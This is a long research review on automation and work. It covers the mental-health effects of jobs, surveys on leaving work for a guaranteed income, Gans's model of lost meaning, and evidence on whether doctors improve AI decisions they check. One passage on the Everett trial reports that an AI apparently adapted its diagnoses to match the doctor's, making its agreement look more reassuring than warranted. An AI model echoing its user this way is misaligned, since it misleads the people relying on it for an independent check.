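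### Retirement and the eight-hour week

Retired people have given up work altogether, usually with an income they can rely on. Paul and colleagues compared both them and the unemployed with people in jobs. They measured each gap as

d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation.

Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| What people in jobs have more of | Gap with unemployed people | Gap with retired people |
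|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no significant gap |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |

Retired people lack company, activity and purpose at least as much as the unemployed do. This supports Jahoda's view that people find it hard to replace these things outside a job. Age may explain some of the lack, because older people may see fewer people and do less for reasons unrelated to leaving work. The figures for retired people also come from only a few studies.

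Students and people who look after a home are much closer to people in jobs. Paul and colleagues attribute this to these groups' ties to employment. A university sets deadlines and timetables much as an employer does, and many parents at home are on leave from a job they will go back to. Even if they are right, students offer a reason for hope, because they get a good deal of structure, contact and status from an institution that does not pay them. A society without jobs could presumably set up other such institutions, though it might have more trouble persuading people to attend once no career depended on it.

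People may also be able to get the mental health benefits of work from far fewer hours than they work now. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used a British survey that followed more than 70,000 people between 2009 and 2018. When people without a job started working up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement.

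These people were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and someone whose depression is lifting may be more likely to look for a few hours' work. Paul and colleagues also cite research in which the latent functions did vary with weekly hours. But the experiment in Bangladesh does not have this selection problem, and the refugees there worked only about seven and a half hours a week. Together, the two results make it fairly plausible that one day's work a week can do a lot of good.

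That would be good news in a mostly automated economy. If machines took over four fifths of the work and people shared the rest equally, someone who now works 40 hours a week would still have eight. That is less than the fifteen hours Keynes expected, and close to what Knell and Rüther have in mind when they propose dividing care into small part-time jobs. It would be little help under full automation, unless people still wanted other people to do that much work.

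The finding also suggests which of Jahoda's functions matter. A person who works only on Thursdays still has to organise the other six days herself. If the job makes her feel much better, it is probably because she is glad to be useful, or to have an answer when people ask what she does, rather than because it fills her time.

### What people say they would choose

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Of those in work, 81% were satisfied with their jobs. Only 26% valued their work mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued it for its own sake, because it gave them purpose, learning or a sense of contributing to society, while 23% cared most about the company and 17% about recognition and prestige. These proportions were much the same for rich and poor and for office and manual workers.

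Most people would nevertheless leave their job if they could have their full salary as a guaranteed income. A woman may like her colleagues more than anything else about her job and still prefer to have her whole week free on the same money. But a fifth of workers would stay even if they could have a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary instead. The share was 21% among people on low incomes, 22% among those on high incomes and 17% among manual workers, so the people who would stay are not mainly well-paid professionals.

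People who valued work for its own sake wanted more money to leave their jobs. The typical person in this group would leave for 80% of salary, compared with 70% for someone who worked mainly for the money. After adjusting for income, occupation and country, Jacobs estimates that the difference shrinks to about two percentage points, or five to six when the calculation includes people who refused every offer. Most people who love their work don't seem to love it much more than free time.

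The survey's questions were hypothetical, and people may not know how they would feel after two years at home. Most lottery winners have kept working, although few won enough to replace a salary. Someone who would leave her present job might want a better one, which she could not get under full automation. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford. The company has an interest in how the public sees automation, but it is not obvious which answers would have suited it.

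A poll reported by TIME (2026) seems to point the other way. Of just over 1,000 people in 60 countries, 52% would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% in one with guaranteed income. However, the poll asked about a whole society, while Jacobs asked workers about their own job. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the poll, thinks people trust work to get them ahead more than they trust an AI economy to pay them a good and stable income. If so, many of the 52% may be worried about the political dangers that Drago and Laine describe, and might happily take the income if they believed it would last.

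### Stigma or the lack of work itself

Nearly all this research took place in societies where most adults work or expect to. An unemployed man in such a society may be miserable because he has nothing useful to do, because his neighbours think he is lazy, or because he thinks so himself. In a fully automated economy his neighbours would have no jobs either, so the shame of seeming lazy might disappear. If that shame explains most of the misery, studies of unemployment are a poor guide to life in such an economy.

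Retired people help separate the two explanations, because they have no job but hardly anyone blames them for it. The table shows that they keep nearly all the status that unemployed people lose. Multiplying each gap in the table by its coefficient for mental health gives a rough estimate of the effect. Losing the five latent functions would leave unemployed people's mental health 0.32 standard deviations below that of people with jobs, and retired people's 0.19 below. Most of the difference between unemployed and retired people comes from status. But retired people still lose something, and nearly half of their loss comes from a lack of purpose. The coefficients are correlations, so the calculation can only suggest how much stigma matters.

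In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to study people who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives changed very little, since they had no job before or after retiring. Yet their satisfaction with life rose substantially, while people who retired from a job were on average about as satisfied as before. The unemployed had apparently suffered from not working when they were expected to, and felt better once that expectation ended.

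In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also out of work. This held for both regional unemployment and a partner's unemployment, and was clearest among men. A natural explanation is that unemployment carries less stigma where it is common, but people who lose their jobs in a regional slump may also have been in better mental health beforehand than those who lose them in a boom.

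Stigma alone does not easily explain how unemployment affected people in Marienthal. Most families in the village had nobody in work, so there were few employed neighbours to look down on them, yet they still did little with their free time. But they were also very poor, which people in a fully automated society need not be.

The refugee camps pose a similar problem. Only 11% of the participants had worked in the previous month, so being without a job was normal, yet work still did them good. Participants may still have felt ashamed of not working, though. The men who received cash came from a community that expects men to provide for their families, and that expectation had evidently survived two years in a place where hardly any man could meet it. People may go on feeling ashamed of not working long after there is no work for them to do.

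Removing the shame altogether may take a different upbringing. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* points to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who did not work for pay or look to work for meaning. They show that a class of people can live without jobs and think well of themselves. But their self-regard depended partly on having so many people beneath them, which is not possible for everyone. Some of them also governed, so they still had necessary work to do.

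On this evidence, stigma probably accounts for much of what unemployed people suffer, but a lack of purpose seems to hurt people even when nobody blames them for not working. The first people to lose their jobs to machines would face both. A nurse who lost her job at fifty while her friends were still working would have to explain why she wasn't working, whereas her granddaughter might never be asked. A government could help the nurse by calling her retired instead of unemployed. The evidence from German pensioners suggests that this would work, although people might be less willing to accept the label for a man of thirty.

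## Does automation make the remaining jobs less meaningful?

Many people will keep their jobs for years after machines can do parts of them. A nurse in that position still has her wage, her colleagues and an answer when people ask what she does. But she may feel differently about watching a patient all night if she knows a machine could do it just as well.

### Gans's model

In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Gans models workers who get two kinds of meaning from a job, one from producing something useful and the other from the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do a nurse's task leaves the first unchanged, since the nurse's work still helps the patient, but it weakens the second even if nobody uses the machine. This loss comes from the machine merely being available, whereas the achievement gaps that Danaher and Nyholm describe open up when a machine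 takes over some of the work.

People often accept lower pay for work they find meaningful, so a loss of meaning can raise the wage an employer has to offer. Suppose the nurse could take another job that is worth 130 a shift to her, counting both the pay and everything else she likes about it. On her own ward, being useful is worth 15 to her and making a difference is worth another 15. The lowest wage that will keep her is

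wage = 130 − 15 − 15 = 100.

A company then demonstrates a machine that can do her job. If she no longer feels that she makes a difference, the hospital has to pay

wage = 130 − 15 = 115.

Say the machine costs 110 a shift. Before the demonstration, the hospital would have lost money by replacing her with it. Now the hospital saves 5 a shift by doing so, although she does her job as well as ever and the machine is no cheaper.

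These numbers are invented, and taking away all 15 is an exaggeration. As long as the machine costs more than the nurse, her work still saves the hospital money, though that may not be the difference she wanted to make when she became a nurse.

### Who gains and who loses

A developer that sells access to a machine can charge more if the human alternative becomes more expensive. In the example, the company spends 110 a shift to supply the machine and can charge the hospital up to 115. Before its own demonstration, it could not have charged more than 100. The company therefore gains up to 5 a shift, and the hospital pays up to 15 more than it used to. The nurse moves to the other job, which she values as much as her old one. The company profits even though it, the hospital and the nurse are together 10 a shift worse off.

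Gans calls the lost meaning an externality, which is a harm that someone causes to others without compensating them. He also separates a machine's technical quality from its public salience, or how aware people are of it. A better machine at least does better work, but a publicity campaign that only makes nurses think about the machine more weakens their work without any such benefit.

The same incentive can affect which machines a company develops. Suppose it could build one of two machines, each costing 90 a shift to supply. The first would replace a billing clerk who earns 105 and does not care whether the work depends on her. The second would replace the nurse, who earns 100. Replacing the clerk would save more overall, 15 a shift compared with 10. But the company could charge only 105 for the clerk's machine and up to 115 for the nurse's, so it would profit more from automating the nurse's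 job, which is more meaningful and pays less.

Wages may not adjust fully. A nurse at another hospital, which has no use for the machine, might have an old contract that pays 120, although she would have stayed for 100. After the demonstration she would need 115 to stay, so she stays and bears the whole loss of 15. If her contract paid 110, she would bear 10 of the loss and the hospital would have to add 5 to keep her. In Gans's model, workers on inherited contracts bear the loss up to the size of what economists call their *rent*, the amount by which their pay exceeds the least they would have accepted before the demonstration. The developer has no reason to take this loss into account, because the second hospital was never going to be a customer.

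The first nurse's wage rose because she could move to a job that still felt worthwhile. But if machines could do every job, that one might also be worth 15 less to her, and she would stay on her own ward for a wage of 100. The hospital would not replace her with a machine that costs 110, but she would be 15 worse off with no rise in pay. A guaranteed income would help her, because she could afford to stay at home unless the hospital offered more.

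### Whether AI reaches the tasks people value

This loss would matter less if machines mostly took over work that nobody much liked, which seemed a reasonable hope ten years ago. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on 417 occupations in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They scored each occupation by averaging the percentage of workers who were satisfied with their job and the percentage who said it made the world a better place, using a survey of 2.7 million people by the pay-data company Payscale. They then compared the scores with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation.

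A well-known estimate from 2013 rates how likely computers are to take over each occupation. Occupations rated certain to be taken over scored about 17 percentage points lower than those rated certain not to be. An estimate from 2023 measures the share of an occupation's tasks that language models, with suitable software, could help people do in half the time. The most exposed occupations by this measure scored about 5 points higher than the least exposed. The paper names teachers, therapists and senior executives among the people whose satisfying work AI now threatens.

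O'Neill and colleagues write that the old relationship "weakens — or even reverses". "Weakens" is the safer word, because the 2023 estimate explains only about 1% of the variation in scores, compared with 27% for the 2013 estimate. The two estimates also measure different things, so some of the change may come from the measure rather than the technology. The survey ran from 2013 to 2015, long before people used chatbots at work, so it can't show whether AI has since made any jobs worse.

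In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers 33 questions about tasks they knew well (171 tasks in total), including whether a task made them happy and whether they were free to decide how to do it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then answered the same questions in the role of a worker for 10,131 tasks. Using an index based on patents, the researchers compared 3,179 tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up with 2,349 less exposed tasks. Answers to seven of the 33 questions differed clearly between the two groups.

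| Rating of the task | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed ones (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Requires new ideas | +0.29 |
| Makes the worker feel happy | +0.13 |
| Leaves the worker free to decide how to do it | +0.11 |
| Makes the worker feel supported and connected | −0.11 |
| Helps to build relationships | −0.15 |
| Requires responding to other people's emotions | −0.21 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

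The differences are small, and the largest positive one is doubtful. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, the pattern held for six of the questions but not for new ideas. The results for happiness and freedom are more reliable, but the gaps are little more than a tenth of a point.

Two other questions are closer to what Gans has in mind: whether the task felt meaningful and worthwhile, and whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. Neither is among the seven. So AI seems to reach tasks that people enjoy slightly more, but the study gives little reason to think they also find those tasks more meaningful.

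The negative results are encouraging for people in Imas's relational sector. If patients want a person with them, a machine that can do everything else cannot replace a nurse, and she can keep feeling that she makes a difference.

Ranjit and colleagues fear "mass demoralization" more than mass unemployment, and suggest practical ways to avoid it. Software could ask a designer for a rough sketch before offering its own, or let her mark the parts she wants to do herself. They also want workers to have a say in which tasks their employer automates. These measures seem like good ways to protect enjoyment and freedom, but they would do less for the kind of meaning Gans describes, because the designer would still know the program could have produced a layout in seconds.

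Employers may also have their own reason to automate the tasks people like. In *But I Like Doing This!* (2026), Gans considers workers on hourly contracts who enjoy some tasks more than others. An employer can pay the designer to spend at least an hour a day resizing old logos, but cannot easily stop her from spending longer than it wants on new ones. Automating the design of new logos solves that problem. Gans calls this reason to automate a "containment motive", and in his model it disappears if the employer can offer a salary for a particular mix of tasks.

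### What people report when they use AI at work

The clearest gain comes from South Korea, where Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Generative AI had reduced working time by an average of 3.8% among those who had used it for work in the previous week. Workers who saved an extra 10% of their working time reported about 0.4 points more improvement in job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5.

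This probably has more to do with rest than with meaning. Time savings barely correlated with changes in output, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure during the working day. A clerk who finishes her reports early and takes a longer coffee break may well be happier with her job without finding the reports any more worthwhile.

Suh and Oh also asked which tasks gave people fulfilment or a sense of achievement, and found that the share of time workers spent on them rose in some occupations and fell in others. A single task accounted for about 70% of the time a typical user saved, so whether her job becomes less meaningful may depend largely on whether she liked that task. A doctor whose AI writes up her notes has more time for her patients, while a copywriter whose AI produces the first drafts may spend her day correcting them.

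The survey asked people to remember how they worked before they used AI, which is less reliable than asking them at the time. People who had happily adopted AI may also have credited it with improvements that had other causes.

Programmers seem less enthusiastic about AI's effect on how work feels. In a questionnaire at the start of a field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half disagreed that AI makes their work more fulfilling. On average, they rated its effect on motivation as neutral, and they mainly associated it with efficiency and a lighter workload. These answers are only weak evidence that AI makes work less fulfilling, because those who disagreed may think it makes no difference.

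*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports two surveys of staff at a research organisation that was introducing Microsoft's Copilot, with 106 responses in the first round and 90 in the second. Attitudes changed gradually, and most effects were small to moderate. But the surveys focused on whether staff accepted the software and found it useful, and people can find a tool useful and still miss doing the work themselves.

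### How much of the mechanism researchers have observed

Gans assumes that workers care about more than their pay. Jacobs's survey and the experiment with refugees in Bangladesh are good evidence for that. The evidence that AI can now do tasks people enjoy is weaker.

The rest of the argument is still only a theoretical model. The studies of exposure and AI use do not test whether work feels less worthwhile when a machine could do it but nobody uses the machine, whether employers then have to pay more, or whether developers profit from the difference. Suh and Oh's users had AI doing some of their work, so their answers do not show how much of the effect came from using it and how much from knowing what it can do.

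The effect on wages could also be much smaller than in the nurse's case. In Jacobs's survey, people who valued work for its own sake wanted only slightly more money to give it up. But they were answering a question about leaving a job for a guaranteed income, and someone might want much more to stay in a job that had become pointless.

A fairly cheap experiment could test the central claim. Researchers could show half of a group of workers a convincing demonstration of a machine doing their task, then have everyone continue the task without it. A week later, they could ask what pay each person would accept for another week, with real offers like those in Bangladesh. If the workers who had seen the machine wanted more, Gans would have the most important evidence his model lacks. The researchers could ask again after a year, since people may get used to the machine.

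## Do people improve the decisions of AI systems they check?

Experiments have often found that people who check an AI's decisions make them worse when the AI is more accurate than they are. A doctor who keeps her job to check an AI's diagnoses may wonder, like the nurse in Gans's model, whether she still makes a difference. Her hospital can find out by comparing how many of the AI's mistakes she corrects with how many of its right answers she changes to wrong ones.

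### What a reviewer has to get right

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and reports whether each one shows a tumour. It is right about 900 of them, while a doctor working alone would be right about 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, the scans divide like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

The 80 scans that only the doctor gets right are the reason to have her check the AI. She must know or notice something about them that the AI's answer leaves out. But she also wrongly disagrees with the AI about 180 others. The hospital would get 800 right answers if she always kept to her own opinion, in which case it would have wasted the money it spent on the AI, and 900 if she always accepted the AI's answer, in which case it would be wasting her time.

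To do better than 900, she has to recognise when to overrule the AI. Say she does so on 40 of the 80 scans where she is right and on 27 of the 180 where she is wrong. The number of right answers is then

900 + 40 − 27 = 913.

She has improved the AI's decisions even though she is less accurate than it is.

In general, let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. Checking raises accuracy if

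c(1 − a) > s × a,

which is the same as

c/s > a/(1 − a).

This doctor corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its right answers, so c/s is about 13. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, c/s has to be more than 9, and she passes. With one that is right 99% of the time, it has to be more than 99. If her habits stay the same, the results for 1,000 scans are:

| AI alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | After her check |
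|---|---|---|---|
| 800 right | 80 | 24 | 856 right |
| 900 right | 40 | 27 | 913 right |
| 990 right | 4 | 30 | 964 right |

The checker stops helping once the AI is right about 93% of the time, even if she is as good at her job as before, because a more accurate AI leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. She could overrule it less often, but to improve the decisions of an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 250 of its right answers while still catching 40% of its errors.

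The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the 4 errors she corrects are missed tumours and the 30 she introduces are false alarms, a hospital that thinks a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm should still want her to check. But it might get some of the same benefit more cheaply by setting the AI to flag more scans.

### Why centaur chess stopped working

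Chess players have already tried working in teams with computers, and Garry Kasparov's hopes for such teams were reasonable at the time. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs used three computers, and much of their skill lay in knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. Programs then were very good at calculation but often misjudged long-term plans, so a partner who understood their weaknesses had many errors to correct.

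As the programs improved, those errors became rarer and harder for people to see, so a player who overruled the program became more likely to replace a good move with a worse one. People could stop being useful partners even if they played as well as before.

Chess is an extreme case because the program has all the relevant information. A doctor can examine the patient and notice things a scan doesn't show, such as a wince when he sits up. People may therefore be able to improve AI decisions for longer in medicine than in chess, but probably only by using such information, rather than by thinking harder about the same scan.

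### Experiments with older systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper gives the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, a measure much like the d that Paul and colleagues used to compare workers with retired people.

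People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers gave people two tasks with the same kind of screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with the AI alone, people working with it got 40 fewer right answers per 1,000 reviews and 170 more per 1,000 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

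Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but seemed to raise it when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). There were only 34 results for creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

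An experiment with 227 professional radiologists helps to explain the losses. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to read chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, sometimes the predictions of an AI from 2019, and sometimes both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it.

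The radiologists therefore had something to add, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions. They gave those predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinion, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on one X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate for that patient to 60%. The AI also gives 60%, because of the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 60%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will multiply the two odds of 1.5 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and arrive at 69%.

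The AI's help improved radiologists' diagnoses when its prediction was close to certain and made them worse when the prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. They also calculate that a radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction correctly with their own judgment.

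### Trials with language models

Doctors in an early trial did little better at diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 than without it, even though language models can explain themselves and answer questions instead of giving only a probability. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that the median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports.

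In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 doctors on the same written cases, using a version of GPT-4 that they had set up for collaboration. It compared its own diagnoses with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and criticised both. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its lead over the doctors who used it could have been due to chance. Better design apparently helped doctors score about as well as the AI, but there was no sign that they did better than it.

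The trial also showed that a second opinion can easily lose its independence. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's own list included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI had apparently adapted its answers to hers, so she may have found its agreement more reassuring than she should have.

*RareLens* (2026), a study of an AI system for rare diseases, also found that doctors did much better after seeing the system's output, but not as well as the system alone.

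These trials are somewhat unfair to doctors because they use written cases. Somebody has already examined the patient, noticed what matters and typed it up, so the AI is given much of what a doctor would contribute. Trials with real patients avoid this problem, but they generally don't let the AI decide alone.

In Kenya, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. The model seemed safe, and any benefit was probably modest.

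The latest results from Sweden's large mammography trial are more encouraging. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. For half of the 105,934 women in the trial, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images, and it also marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors find before the next round or within two years. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not much worse, which was the trial's main aim. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms were equally common.

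ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* cites earlier reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial is very good evidence that AI can help radiologists. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone.

### Averaging forecasts

People can average their forecasts with an AI's, so that nobody has to decide when to overrule it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of questions that the paper calls relatively easy. But people could still help an AI that forecasts as well as they do, or better, because, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains, a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add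 more than a stronger one who repeats what the others already think.

Say the AI's average squared error is 1 and a person's is 2. If their errors are unrelated and neither leans in one direction, the average of their forecasts has an error of

(1 + 2)/4 = 0.75,

which is better than either alone. If the AI's error falls to 0.5, a plain average gives (0.5 + 2)/4 = 0.625, and the person now makes the forecast worse. Giving her opinion a weight of one fifth brings the error down to 0.4, so she still helps, but less than before. The more the AI improves, the less weight she should get. If she has read the same news as the AI and drawn the same conclusions, she may add nothing.

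How much people gain from AI may also depend on their own abilities. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams without AI to 14 teams that had a language model. Among the teams with the model, people's abilities predicted performance, but the model's benchmark scores did not. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others went back and forth with it. The result is only suggestive because there were so few teams.

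### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to some of the doctors, who scored significantly lower than those given sound advice, so the training did not fully protect them.

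Giving reasons for the AI's advice can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 34% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77% of the time when it had one. But doctors also resisted wrong advice less often when it had a supporting citation, 35% of the time compared with 92% without one.

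The citations seem to have made doctors more trusting without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Without a citation, doctors rejected 92% of wrong advice and 66% of right advice, a ratio of about 1.4. With one, they rejected 35% and 23%, a ratio of about 1.5. By the same reasoning as with the scans, a doctor who rejects advice at these rates improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong in about two fifths or more of their disagreements where one of them is right.

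Social pressure may also play a part. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that a doctor may find it safer to agree with an AI than to overrule it and risk having to defend a mistake.

But doctors can also trust AI too little. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight, and in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors sometimes ignored correct suggestions and rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. Doctors therefore need to know which of an AI's answers to trust, since telling them to trust it more or less overall would not solve the problem.

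### Bainbridge's irony and the colonoscopy study

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argued that automation leaves people the hardest cases while eroding the skill they need to handle them. The paper was mainly about people who supervised automatic industrial plants. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when the system fails. It tends to fail when something unusual and difficult is happening. But people are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, and they get worse at running a plant by hand if they seldom do it.

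Operators in 1983 had years of manual experience, and Bainbridge worried about successors who would have none. She also noted that a very reliable system may need the most investment in training, because its operators get so little practice. With less practice, the doctor who checks scans would catch a smaller share of the AI's errors over time, while the AI's improvement would also make it harder for her to help.

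*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to exercise it. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without its help. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years of experience on average, found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

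The researchers suspect that the doctors had become less attentive, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. But they did not assign the two periods at random, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

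In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it earlier. They may have come to rely on a program that detected fewer adenomas than they had once found on their own, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Differences in age and sex did not explain the fall, but the patients could have differed in other ways.

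van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that the doctors changed but prefer to call this "skill reallocation". A doctor whose AI reliably spots growths may pay more attention to viewing the whole bowel or deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors say that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

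A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. But the inexperienced doctors who had found more polyps from the start did most of the later examinations, and adjusting for differences between doctors removed nearly all of the lasting improvement. The trial found neither a loss nor a gain in skill, but with so few doctors it could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the results are consistent with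 a fall to about 23%.

A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is also fairly reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations they did without AI. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers matched the patients but did not randomise them, so people with more serious disease may have been more likely to be examined without AI.

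On this evidence, deskilling in colonoscopy is plausible but unproven. The studies also provide little evidence about Bainbridge's worry for the next generation. Even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and none of the studies followed doctors who had worked with AI from their first day.

### Where checking still adds accuracy

People are most likely to improve an AI's decisions on tasks they do better than the AI, as with the birds, but the number of such tasks is shrinking. They can also help with a task the AI does better if they have information it lacks. For example, a nurse who has talked to a patient's daughter may know that the patient stopped taking his pills. This advantage may last longer, but it ends once someone records the information where the AI can use it, such as in the patient's file.

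Checking also works well when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. A lawyer can check that a case cited by an AI exists, and a programmer can run the AI's code. If they overrule the AI only when it fails such a test, they will hardly ever reject a right answer, so they can meet the condition even when the AI is right 99% of the time. A doctor looking at a faint shadow on a scan has no such test, only her opinion to set against the AI's. But where a test exists, machines can run it too, and they may soon do most of this checking.

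In writing and design there is often no single right answer, and the person may know better than the AI what she or her client wants. The gains in Vaccaro's creative tasks are consistent with this, although they are uncertain. Criminal sentencing is harder to assess because people disagree about what a sentence is for, and a court may have moral reasons to keep a judge even if she doesn't make sentences more accurate.

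People are least likely to help when they check all of a superior AI's decisions using the same information it had. They could still help by checking selected cases. Suppose the AI that gets 990 of 1,000 scans right marks 40 as uncertain, and those 40 include 8 of its 10 errors. If the doctor checks only the 40, and corrects errors and changes right answers to wrong ones at the same rates as before, she corrects about 3 errors and introduces 1. The total rises to 992 correct scans, compared with 964 if she checked them all.

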